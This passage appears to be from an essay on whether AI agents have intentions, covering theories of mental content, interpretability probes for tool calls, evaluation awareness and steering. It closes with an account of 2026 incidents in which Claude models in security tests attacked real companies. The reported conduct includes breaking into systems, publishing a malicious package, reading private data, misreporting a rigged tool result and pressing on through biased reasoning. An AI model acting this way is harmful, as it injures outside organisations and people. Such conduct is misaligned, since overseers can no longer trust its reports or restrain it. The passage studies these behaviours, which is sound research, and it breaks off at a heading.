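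After many years on Twin Earth, his word might come to mean XYZ. The philosopher Gareth Evans described a similar shift in what a name refers to. A young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village, and many years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. They are wrong at first, but as the newcomer becomes the source of more of what they associate with the name, it gradually comes to refer to him. An ordinary deployed model has less opportunity for such a shift, because its weights stay the same and each new conversation starts without the earlier ones. A notes file that it reads every day could make a shift more likely.

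### Content fixed by training

On other theories, a representation's content depends on its history. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argued that a thing's function depends on which of its ancestors' effects explain why it exists. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive, and a heart that can't pump still has that function. Millikan applies the same idea to representation. A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark moving things. The signal that triggers the tongue helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so the signal represents food. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the frog misrepresents the pellet as food, because the signal still has the same history.

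Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows both natural selection and learning from feedback to establish functions. This makes a historical theory easier to apply to neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training. If training gave some of a model's states the function of bringing about payments, then an agent that calls a mock tries to pay and fails, like the frog that snaps at the pellet.

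The table compares how the theories apply to the two copies. The last column covers the case where an engineer replaces the live interface with a mock for one call today.

| What fixes the content | Do the two copies intend the same thing? | Does today's replacement change what the agent intends? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states only | Yes | No |
| Present surroundings | Probably not | Probably not, unless it lasts |
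| Training history | Yes | No |

In every row, the replacement changes whether the supplier gets paid. Externalism about content therefore differs from the claim that acts depend on tools. On a historical theory, content depends on things outside the network, but replacing a tool today changes the act without changing the content.

Conversely, two agents might perform the same act with different intentions. Suppose engineers train one network on real commerce and another on a shopping game in which "payment" means moving tokens between players, and by an extraordinary coincidence the two networks end up with identical weights. If both are connected to live banks, both agents pay their suppliers. On a historical theory of content, however, only the first intends to pay, while the second intends to move tokens in a game.

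This example also shows a weakness of historical theories. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, creating an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate would behave just as he did, but Davidson thought it would have no thoughts because it had no history. Many people find this hard to accept. The problem is also practical, because a bank deciding whether to give either of the two identical networks access would get no help from a difference in content that never affected their calls.

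Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to AI. They imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that rejects a woman for a mortgage because it classifies her as high risk, and ask what makes its output mean "high risk". They argue that looking inside the network is the wrong way to find out, just as examining a coin's molecules is the wrong way to learn why it is valuable. Internal states may partly determine content, but content also depends on the environment and on society.

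Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which a name refers to someone because a chain of speakers connects it to an original naming. SmartCredit's developers trained it to match cases that people had labelled "high risk". Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training, rather than a naming ceremony, anchors its output to the property of being high risk.

They acknowledge that this leaves much open. Suppose a programmer runs out of real loan records and invents some more. The invented borrowers aren't high or low risk, so the output might be anchored to the property the programmer intended to mark or to whatever the labelled cases have in common. The same problem arises for an agent that learned to use send_payment entirely with mocks. If the developers' intention is what counts, the agent learned to make payments, but if it's the shared property of the training cases, the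 agent may have learned only to produce calls that return "success".

Even the error measure used in training could affect what a network's output is about. Cappelen and Dever compare two measures for a borrower who really is high risk. If the network's estimate of that risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, the penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score and by 50% under log loss. Networks trained with the two measures will make different errors, so a theory of content could assign them different properties. Cappelen and Dever propose preferring whichever theory gives the *interpreter* the most knowledge. They accept that what an AI system's output is about can then vary with the interpreter's aims.

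Whether the agent meant to pay the supplier shouldn't depend on what someone investigating the payment hopes to learn, but on this approach it does. The approach seems better suited to a credit score, which exists to inform its readers, than to an intention, which is supposed to explain what the agent did.

Historical theories also need a rule for copies. Cappelen and Dever consider a network trained on photographs of ducks in Oslo and then emailed to a computer in Austin, and ask whether the copy's states are still about ducks. It would be surprising if they weren't, and the table above assumes that a copy keeps the original's content. But Cappelen and Dever think many such questions may have no answer until people settle on ways of talking about AI systems.

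### If models have no intentions

All of this may be irrelevant if models don't have beliefs or intentions. Some philosophers think these states require consciousness, understanding or a mind, and that models lack what is required. If they are right, an agent that calls a mock payment tool hasn't tried and failed to pay, because it never tried to do anything.

Chalmers replies that researchers can use *generalised* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat probably has no beliefs or desires, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. We can define similar states for AI systems and use them to explain and predict their behaviour. Whether any of these states are genuine beliefs or desires is a further question, which Chalmers thinks depends partly on how we use the words.

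This reply is enough to preserve the distinction between aims and outcomes. If someone disconnects the boiler, the thermostat still has the goal of 70 degrees but no longer achieves it. In the same undemanding sense, an agent can have the goal of paying a supplier and fail because its tool is a mock. But having a goal in this sense has little bearing on whether an agent is to blame, since nobody blames a thermostat. It may not be enough for action in Davidson's sense either, which requires an intention.

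Generalised goals also need contents, which are especially hard to determine for language models. Their initial training rewards them for predicting words, so Chalmers asks whether their attitudes are mainly about words or about the world. When an agent emits a payment call, its goal could be that the supplier gets paid or merely that a suitable string comes next. If the interface is live, the same call satisfies both goals. Chalmers thinks models can represent the world beyond language, but he calls the question tricky.

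A rejected transfer could help separate the two goals. If the tool returns an error showing that the bank rejected the transfer, an agent whose goal was the payment should look for another way to pay, while an agent whose goal was the string has nothing left to do. Another attempt would only suggest that the goal was the payment, because a model could also have learned that suitable text after an error usually contains another attempt.

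### Why behaviour may be needed too

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that current methods for looking inside models are too coarse to identify beliefs, desires and intentions on their own. Researchers usually list the features that a mental state should have and look for an internal representation with those features. For belief, the representation might have to be generally accurate, cohere with others, work across many subjects and guide the model's output. Friedman and Duede object that other states can have the same features.

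Their main example is *acceptance*, a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide what a person says and does. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across settings, while acceptance varies with practical stakes. A probe that detects "this payment is simulated" in an agent's activations may not show whether the agent believes it or only accepts it for the task. The same uncertainty applies to what Claude models believed when they attacked real systems in 2026.

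Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions, using work by the philosopher Iwan Williams. Williams examined internal representations that carry a task through a model's computation, and others that directly promote a particular output. He found that some resemble intentions because they have the function of bringing something about, can be abstract, and can concern words at least ten tokens ahead. But they seemed to lack the commitment of human intentions. For example, when a model planned to end a line of verse with one rhyming word, a rival word still influenced how it wrote the line.

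Williams concluded that if these states are intentions, they differ from ours. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a "plan B" in mind and often choose a first plan that leaves the second one open. Someone who intends to take the train may still pack for a long drive. This is a fair objection to treating the rival word as decisive, and it shows that looking at one representation during one task may be too narrow a test. It doesn't show that the model was committed to its first choice.

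Friedman and Duede recommend observing how a model behaves as its surroundings change, and they explicitly count its available tools as part of those surroundings. They also suggest varying its training, its instructions and the earlier conversation. In one study they discuss, Geng et al. (2025) asked models for their views and recorded what they chose through tool calls. For example, a model might say whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices changed. Friedman and Duede point out that this finding is useful even if the models have no beliefs.

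They still see a role for mechanistic research, which they compare to the study of feathers. Nobody would discover flight by examining an isolated ostrich feather, but once we know that birds fly by flapping their wings, we can ask what feathers contribute. Their criticism is strongest against probes that detect only correlations. It is weaker when researchers also change the activations and see what the model does next, because that also tests behaviour.

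Swapping a live interface for a perfect imitation can't change the model's behaviour, so a behavioural test has to change something the model can read. Experimenters could tell a payment agent that its tool is only a simulation and vary the amount on a suspicious invoice from $5 to $500,000. An agent that firmly believed them would have little reason to treat the amounts differently. If the agent paid the small invoice but asked for approval of the large one, it might be accepting the description only while the stakes were low. Or it might have learned that large payments usually need approval, even in training exercises. Its activations could help distinguish these explanations.

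## What interpretability can read before a tool call

A harness could check a model's activations before it runs a tool call, and hold the call back if they suggested a problem. How useful this would be depends on whether the activations carry information about the call itself (its function and arguments), its intended effect (the supplier receives 500 dollars) or its actual effect (500 dollars left the account). A probe can only learn to predict the labels in its training data, so the source of those labels largely determines which of the three it predicts.

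### Whether a step needs a tool

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Their data came from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, which records agents working through multi-step tasks. They cut each record just before a step, gave the model everything up to that point, and averaged its activations over the last 32 tokens. A sparse autoencoder converted these averages into features, which the probes took as input. The activations therefore came from before the model had written any of the step's output, including any tool call.

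One probe predicts whether a step needs a tool, which the dataset defines as the next recorded action being a tool call. On steps that Tatsat and Shater kept out of training, the probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. About half of these steps needed a tool, so guessing would score about 50%. Probes that read the raw activations instead of sparse autoencoder features did better, at 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the sparse features because an auditor can inspect which ones set off a warning.

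The labels describe what the recorded agent did, which may differ from what the model under study is about to do. When GPT-OSS worked through 760 held-out episodes itself, it failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe still signalled that a tool was needed in about 75% of these failures, almost the same as its 74% success rate on all tool-needing steps in the main test. If the probe were detecting a decision to call a tool, it should have signalled this much less often when no call followed. It probably detects that the task requires a tool, whatever the model does next.

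This makes the probe useful for catching omissions. If the payment agent were about to write "I've paid the supplier" without calling a tool, the probe could signal that the step needed one, and the harness could then check. But the probe would be measuring a property of the invoice task, so its reading would be much the same if the agent were about to pay.

Tatsat and Shater also tested which features the probe relied on. Removing the ten most important ones changed 4 of 10 predictions for GPT-OSS, while removing the top 200 changed only 1 of 10 for Gemma. This doesn't show whether the models themselves use those features to choose their calls. Testing that would require removing the features while the model writes its output and checking whether its calls change, which Tatsat and Shater leave for future work.

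### How risky the next call is

A separate probe sorts upcoming tool calls into low, medium and high risk. Tatsat and Shater assigned these labels using groups of keywords and tool names. Tools that search or look things up are low risk, tools that write files are medium, and tools that log in, send messages or run commands are high. The scheme is rough. It puts "run-code" in the medium tier and "python_exec" in the high tier, though both names suggest running code.

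The probe matched the labels for 90.3% of GPT-OSS's calls and 88.5% of Gemma's. Most of the calls were low risk, so answering "low" every time would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. The results for high-risk calls are more informative: the GPT-OSS probe recognised 49 of the 69 and raised 20 false alarms. The probe clearly picks up some information about risk, but a bank that relied on it would miss almost three in ten high-risk calls.

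The features that contributed most to the risk probe often concerned passwords, accounts and logging in. Tatsat and Shater take this as a sign that the probe uses cues about consequences from the context and doesn't rely only on tool names. But the high-risk tier includes tools named "modifypassword", "forgotpassword" and "getusertoken". A probe that had learned only to recognise conversations about passwords would use the same features.

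The risk probe also transferred poorly to new tools. Tatsat and Shater applied both probes, without retraining, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which uses different tools and a different format. The tool-need probe matched the benchmark's labels on about 88% of steps for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma, but the risk probe matched them on only 47% and 44%. Risk probes on raw activations did slightly better, at 52% and 53%. In one stock-trading episode, the risk probe's output was "high" at all five steps, including two that only looked up an order or an account.

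The labels may be partly to blame, because Tatsat and Shater had to sort the benchmark's tools into their three tiers by rule of thumb. But a company that wants to use the probe would have the same problem sorting its own tools.

### Errors in a finished call

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) read activations slightly later, after the model has written a call but before the harness runs it. They trained a small neural network to classify the call as correct or mistaken from the final layer's activations at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket.

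Healy and colleagues took conversations from a public dataset, removed the reference call from each, and had the model write its own. They labeled the model's call an error if its function or arguments differed from the reference. For example, if the reference call is send_payment(supplier, 500) and the model writes 50 instead of 500, the call is an error even if the tool is a mock and no supplier exists. A call that would have had exactly the right effect is also an error if it uses a different function. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when two functions are equivalent.

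Most of the tasks involved calculations, such as loan repayments and body mass index. The table shows the results for three models, alongside the score for a rule that accepts every call.

| Model | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting every call | Share of errors the classifier caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen 7B | 74% | 83% | 62% |

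For Qwen, the classifier was less accurate than accepting every call, and about two thirds of its alarms were false. It did catch errors that accepting every call would miss, so it could still be worth using if errors were serious and alarms were easy to check.

Healy and colleagues found that running each request three times and checking whether the calls agreed was more accurate than reading activations. This method, which doesn't look inside the model, identified correct and mistaken calls with about 94% accuracy for all three models. It also caught more of GPT-OSS's errors (79%) and Llama's (73%), though fewer of Qwen's. Reading activations is faster because the classifier uses numbers the network has already computed and needs no extra runs.

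### Page elements that don't exist

Aghzal and colleagues studied a web-agent mistake that depends on the agent's surroundings. They ran the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 episodes of browsing live websites, with up to ten actions in each. On every page, they gave the model a list of the available actions and told it to choose one. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% targeted page elements that weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website, the model tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

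Aghzal and colleagues translated activations in the model's later layers into the words those activations favoured. Before many of these mistakes, the words were "Search", "Find" or "Explore", which are plausible names for buttons that the page lacked. The model seems to have applied a common way of using websites without accounting for what was on this one.

They then looked for the parts of the network responsible for the mistakes by strengthening some components and weakening others. In the best of many attempts, they tripled the output of the attention heads in layer 22, which move information between tokens, and halved the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24, which process each token separately. This fixed 8.9% of the mistaken actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that no small set of components produces the mistakes.

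Activation patching showed more clearly how the input affected the choice. For cases where the model wrote "Search", Aghzal and colleagues added random noise to the activations for one part of the input at a time. The probability of "Search" was 0.67 with noise over the task description and 0.33 with noise over the list of available actions. In the second case, restoring the original activations raised the probability by up to 0.36. The list therefore helped cause the choice, even though the element the model chose wasn't on it.

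But the experiment didn't show which feature of the list mattered. In simpler studies of factual recall, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes a model's answer from Paris to Rome, so the cause is clear. Aghzal and colleagues couldn't find a similar replacement. When they removed the valid action the model had chosen, the model named a missing element only 38% of the time.

Probes were more successful. One probe read the activations at the end of the input, before the model had written anything. Given a random mistaken action and a random valid one, it would rate the mistaken one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues then trained a probe at the point where the model starts to identify the element, and pushed the activations in the direction the probe associated with valid actions. This fixed 85.4% of the mistakes and broke 7.0% of the valid actions, so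 the 8.9% figure greatly understates how far changing activations can correct the model.

However, the probes depended heavily on format, because the direction each had learned partly reflected how the list of actions looked. When Aghzal and colleagues presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of structured data, the same push fixed only 58.1% of the mistakes.

The model's input included the list of buttons on the website, and the probes' labels came from comparing the model's action with that list, so the probes didn't read anything outside the model. If the website removed its "Shop" link just after the software made the list, the agent's click would fail, and no probe could have predicted the failure from the activations.

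### Labels that depend on the training tools

None of the labels in these studies came from observing what a call did.

| Property | Source of the labels | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Tool need (Tatsat and Shater) | The next action in a recorded task | Whether a call is appropriate |
| Tool risk (Tatsat and Shater) | Keywords and tool names | The effect that a tool's name suggests |
| Errors in calls (Healy and colleagues) | A reference call | The call |
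| Missing page elements (Aghzal and colleagues) | The list of actions in the input | The call |

The risk probe comes closest to reading a tool call's effect, but it learns a link between activations and risk labels that held for the tools in its training data. If a company connects a tool named send_payment to a mock, the probe may still flag the call as risky although no money can move. Missing a harmful call is more dangerous. Shi and colleagues found a tool that was described as a file search but deleted files, and a probe trained on ordinary search tools would probably rate a call to it as low risk.

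Like the probe, the model can misjudge what a tool does. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) attributes some tool errors to a mismatch between an agent's internal representation of a tool and what the tool does, often caused by poor documentation. A model may then call an outdated tool and wrongly treat the call as successful. Even a probe that perfectly read the model's representation of risk would reproduce this error.

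Engineers could improve the labels by recording what every training call changed and labeling each call by the damage it did. The probe would then learn which names, amounts and descriptions tend to come before damage. This would improve on keywords, but it would still fail when a familiar description came with an unfamiliar program.

A direct test would keep a tool's description fixed, swap the program behind it, and compare the probe's scores. Neither Tatsat and Shater nor Healy and colleagues ran this test. For a single call, the probe would give the same score with a live bank interface and with a mock, because the program runs only after the network has finished. A score meant to show whether money will move would therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

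Replacing real tools with mocks could greatly reduce a probe's value as a warning of real harm. Tatsat and Shater's GPT-OSS probe raised 69 high-risk alarms, of which 49 matched the labels. Suppose all 49 of those calls would have had serious effects, and an engineer replaced the programs behind a random half of them with mocks. The probe would raise the same 69 alarms, but only about 25 would precede a serious effect.

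The test would still be a useful check on the experiment. If the score for a first call changed after the swap, the cause would have to be something other than the new program, such as a different timestamp or test key prefix in the input, or small variations in the hardware's calculations. If the score stayed the same, the engineers would know that the probe was responding to the call as described, but not whether it was responding to the tool's name, its description or the topic of the conversation. To find that out, they would have to keep the program fixed and change the text.

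Swapping the program becomes more informative once the tool has replied. Suppose the mock returns "simulated transfer, no funds moved" and the agent prepares a second payment. A lower risk score for the second call would suggest that the score reflects evidence about what the tool does. If the score didn't fall, the probe might be relying on the word "payment". The model might also not have used the reply, in which case the probe would be correctly reading the model's incorrect representation of the tool.

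Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case that resembles this second stage. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Explanations from a natural language autoencoder suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. A separate method, which estimates how much individual features contribute to an output, supported this account. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers don't think it had planned to deceive.

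### Whether the model represents its situation as a test

A model's activations may show whether it treats its situation as real, though they can't show whether a tool is real. A model that represents a task as a test might behave more carefully than in ordinary use, or less carefully because it expects no consequences. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

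Anthropic reports using natural language autoencoders to find signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. It also found signs in 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, though Claude never said it suspected a test. The figure was under 1% for real claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

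These percentages depend on how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted. They picked 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, translated the activations at each token into an explanation, and had another model judge whether the explanation referred to a test. One positive judgement was enough to count the transcript. If the judgements were independent, a transcript would have a 26% chance of counting even if only 0.6% of explanations mentioned a test. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model was 26% confident it was in a test, or that it represented a test throughout a quarter of the problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare sets of transcripts.

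Other programming work is the most natural comparison for programming problems. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts in which Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. That 4% rate is still far below 26%, although 50 transcripts is a small sample.

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so these readings can't be checked against true labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. They rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. The measure tended to fall, which is reasonable evidence that the method tracks something related to evaluation awareness.

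The method can also miss awareness that the model expresses openly. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own words did, partly because 50 tokens cover little of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the explanations for tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion didn't mention it.

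Autoencoders also produce false claims. One explanation of a short poem about a rabbit included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly constant during training, but they could measure it only for claims about the text. Claims such as "the model suspects a test" might be false more often, less often or equally often, because they can't be checked against a transcript.

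The 26% figure also doesn't measure what the model represented while writing a tool call, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues excluded tool calls when they picked their tokens. Moreover, "this is a test" doesn't mean the same thing as "this call has no real effects". An agent solving a benchmark problem may edit real files on a real, if isolated, computer, so it could be right that someone is testing it but wrong about what its tools can reach.

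### Steering a model away from suspecting a test

Detecting evaluation awareness in a model's activations doesn't show that it affects what the model does, so researchers test this by changing the activations. They collect prompts that suggest a test and similar prompts that suggest ordinary use, and calculate the average difference between the activations the two sets produce. They then add or subtract this difference while the model works, which is known as steering.

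Activations read at the wrong position can be uninformative. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which uses 204 such prompts, readings at a fixed position often captured meaningless padding tokens, so the researchers had to choose a position for each model. Probes for evaluation awareness may also respond to a prompt's layout, much like the probes for missing page elements, according to a warning from Devbunova cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

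Steering changes the autoencoder's readings. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers made vectors from matched prompts with and without a statement that the model was being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added these vectors on six evaluations, the autoencoder's output showed more signs of awareness of being tested on all six. When they subtracted the vectors, it showed fewer. This result concerns what the model represents and doesn't establish whether the model would have behaved differently.

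The clearest change in behaviour comes from a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a trait they want to study. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues steered such a model away from representing its situation as a test. The model then behaved more like it did in deployment, even though its prompt still contained a sign that it was in a test.

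Changing the prompt may affect a model's behavior more than steering does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model that produces a marker more often when it appears to be in a test. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker to almost zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because people can also evaluate a deployed model. Steering vectors changed the marker's frequency less than the prompts did.

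Results for models without such special training are less clear. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B away from evaluation awareness barely changed how often it favoured its own preservation. This may be because there was little awareness to remove, since words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered responses. Steering it *towards* awareness reduced the rate of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%, which suggests that a model may show less self-preservation when it suspects a test.

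Even when steering changes behaviour, evaluation awareness may not be the reason. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* points out that a steering vector can overlap with other representations, including one that makes a model refuse requests. Suppose the payment agent rejects a fraudulent invoice, but pays it once researchers subtract the "test" vector. The researchers can't tell from the payment alone whether the agent stopped representing the task as a test or the subtraction directly weakened its tendency to refuse.

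Some evidence suggests that these vectors aren't very specific. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. If quite different features all raise the same measure, a change in that measure is weak evidence of which one affected the model's behaviour.

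Evaluation awareness may also come in more than one kind. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B. Sometimes the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought its abilities were being tested. They also inserted reasoning of each kind into responses that hadn't mentioned a test, and 10 of the 11 insertions changed compliance in the expected direction. Steering could therefore halve how often a model mentions a test without changing its behaviour, if most of the mentions it removed were of a kind that didn't affect safety.

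Steering could also alert a model that something unusual is happening. Fonseca Rivera (*Steering Awareness*, 2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best one detected 95.5% of the additions, with no false alarms. Models without this training may be much worse at detecting them. The trained models were also easier to steer than the originals, so detecting the vector didn't help them resist its effects.

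## Attacks on real systems by models told they were in a simulation

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests in which testers had told the models they had no internet access. This resembles giving an agent a payment tool that is described as "simulates a payment" but reaches a live bank. Unlike most break-ins by people, these left a record of the attacker's written reasoning. Researchers could restart the models from any point in that record and examine their activations.

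The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret information (the flag) on a machine and the model has to break in and find it. Irregular, a company that builds such exercises for Anthropic, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models that each environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Anthropic also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. As is usual in capability tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

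Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs. The review had missed some transcripts, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

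### The four incidents

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user on a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that company instead. This happened in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user's account.

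Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python software is available. It spent much of the session trying to register an account, and looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these companies leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

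An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet, concluded that it was in a replica of it, and tried to break into several neighbouring systems. It got into one, and later recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. This model never described its surroundings as simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. Anthropic has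 studied this incident less than the others.

### How Anthropic's account changed

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false beliefs. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they "arguably reasonably" took real systems for parts of the exercise. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the models the right aims and restraints. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

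By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* listed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions alongside the operational failure. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models showed *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in ways that favoured carrying on) and *recklessness* (a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It still found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the task.

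Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Two other METR publications are not part of that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it made no redactions. The other is a November study, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents. Almost all the evidence about these models' reasoning therefore comes from Anthropic, which made them, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.

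Anthropic's researchers read the models' reasoning, interrupted the transcripts to ask questions, and used interpretability tools. They also re-ran models from chosen points in the transcripts, often after editing the evidence before that point, a method called resampling. The table summarises the three incidents they studied in depth.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What it did | What resampling showed |
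|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Downloaded and changed real users' data | Signs that it lacked permission sharply reduced its attacks |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Published a malicious package and entered a real database | Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the original plan |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, and later a real company | Broke into one outside system, then stopped | It usually carried on |

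### Mythos 5 and the signs that its target was real

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's protection against automated registration "smells like the REAL internet". In its next reasoning passage, it noted that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was probably in a simulation. According to Anthropic, it did so because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, which were genuine, and because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

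Anthropic tested whether the model could have read the evidence better by showing each tool result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies hadn't been told they were in a simulation, and they had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. Requiring more evidence before rejecting what the prompt says is also reasonable. Suppose a model starts 95% confident that everything it can reach is simulated, and each independent piece of evidence is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the internet is real start at 1 to 19. After one piece of evidence they are 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. After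 three pieces the probability is 77%, and after five it is 98%.

Trust in the prompt can therefore explain why a model was slow to change its mind, but it can't easily explain why the model took hundreds of actions without changing it. The model might have thought that a good enough simulation would produce all the same evidence as a real system. In that case it needed a test that could distinguish a simulation from a real system, and Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically.

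The model's answers to questions also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, only about 15% did. The figure fell almost to zero after the first *compaction*, a step that condenses a long transcript to fit the model's input, and was still near zero when the model published the package. After a second compaction, it rose to about 40%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the way a transcript is condensed may affect what a model says about its situation.

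Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the answer as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it gave some probability of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing, it called this figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

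The resampling experiments give better evidence about what influenced the model's actions. The researchers restarted the model just before it settled on its plan and edited the preceding text to make the systems look more real, for example by adding certificate details. The share of responses in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

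The model wrote that the target might be real, but it may still have assigned a high probability to being in a simulation. That would do little to excuse the attack. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a gun is loaded shouldn't fire it at a stranger, and malware on a public registry can harm anyone who installs it.

When the researchers added a line identifying the system as a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. Mythos 5 therefore took into account whether its targets were real, but it changed its behavior only when it was nearly certain that they were.

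The model also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

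### Why the research model stopped

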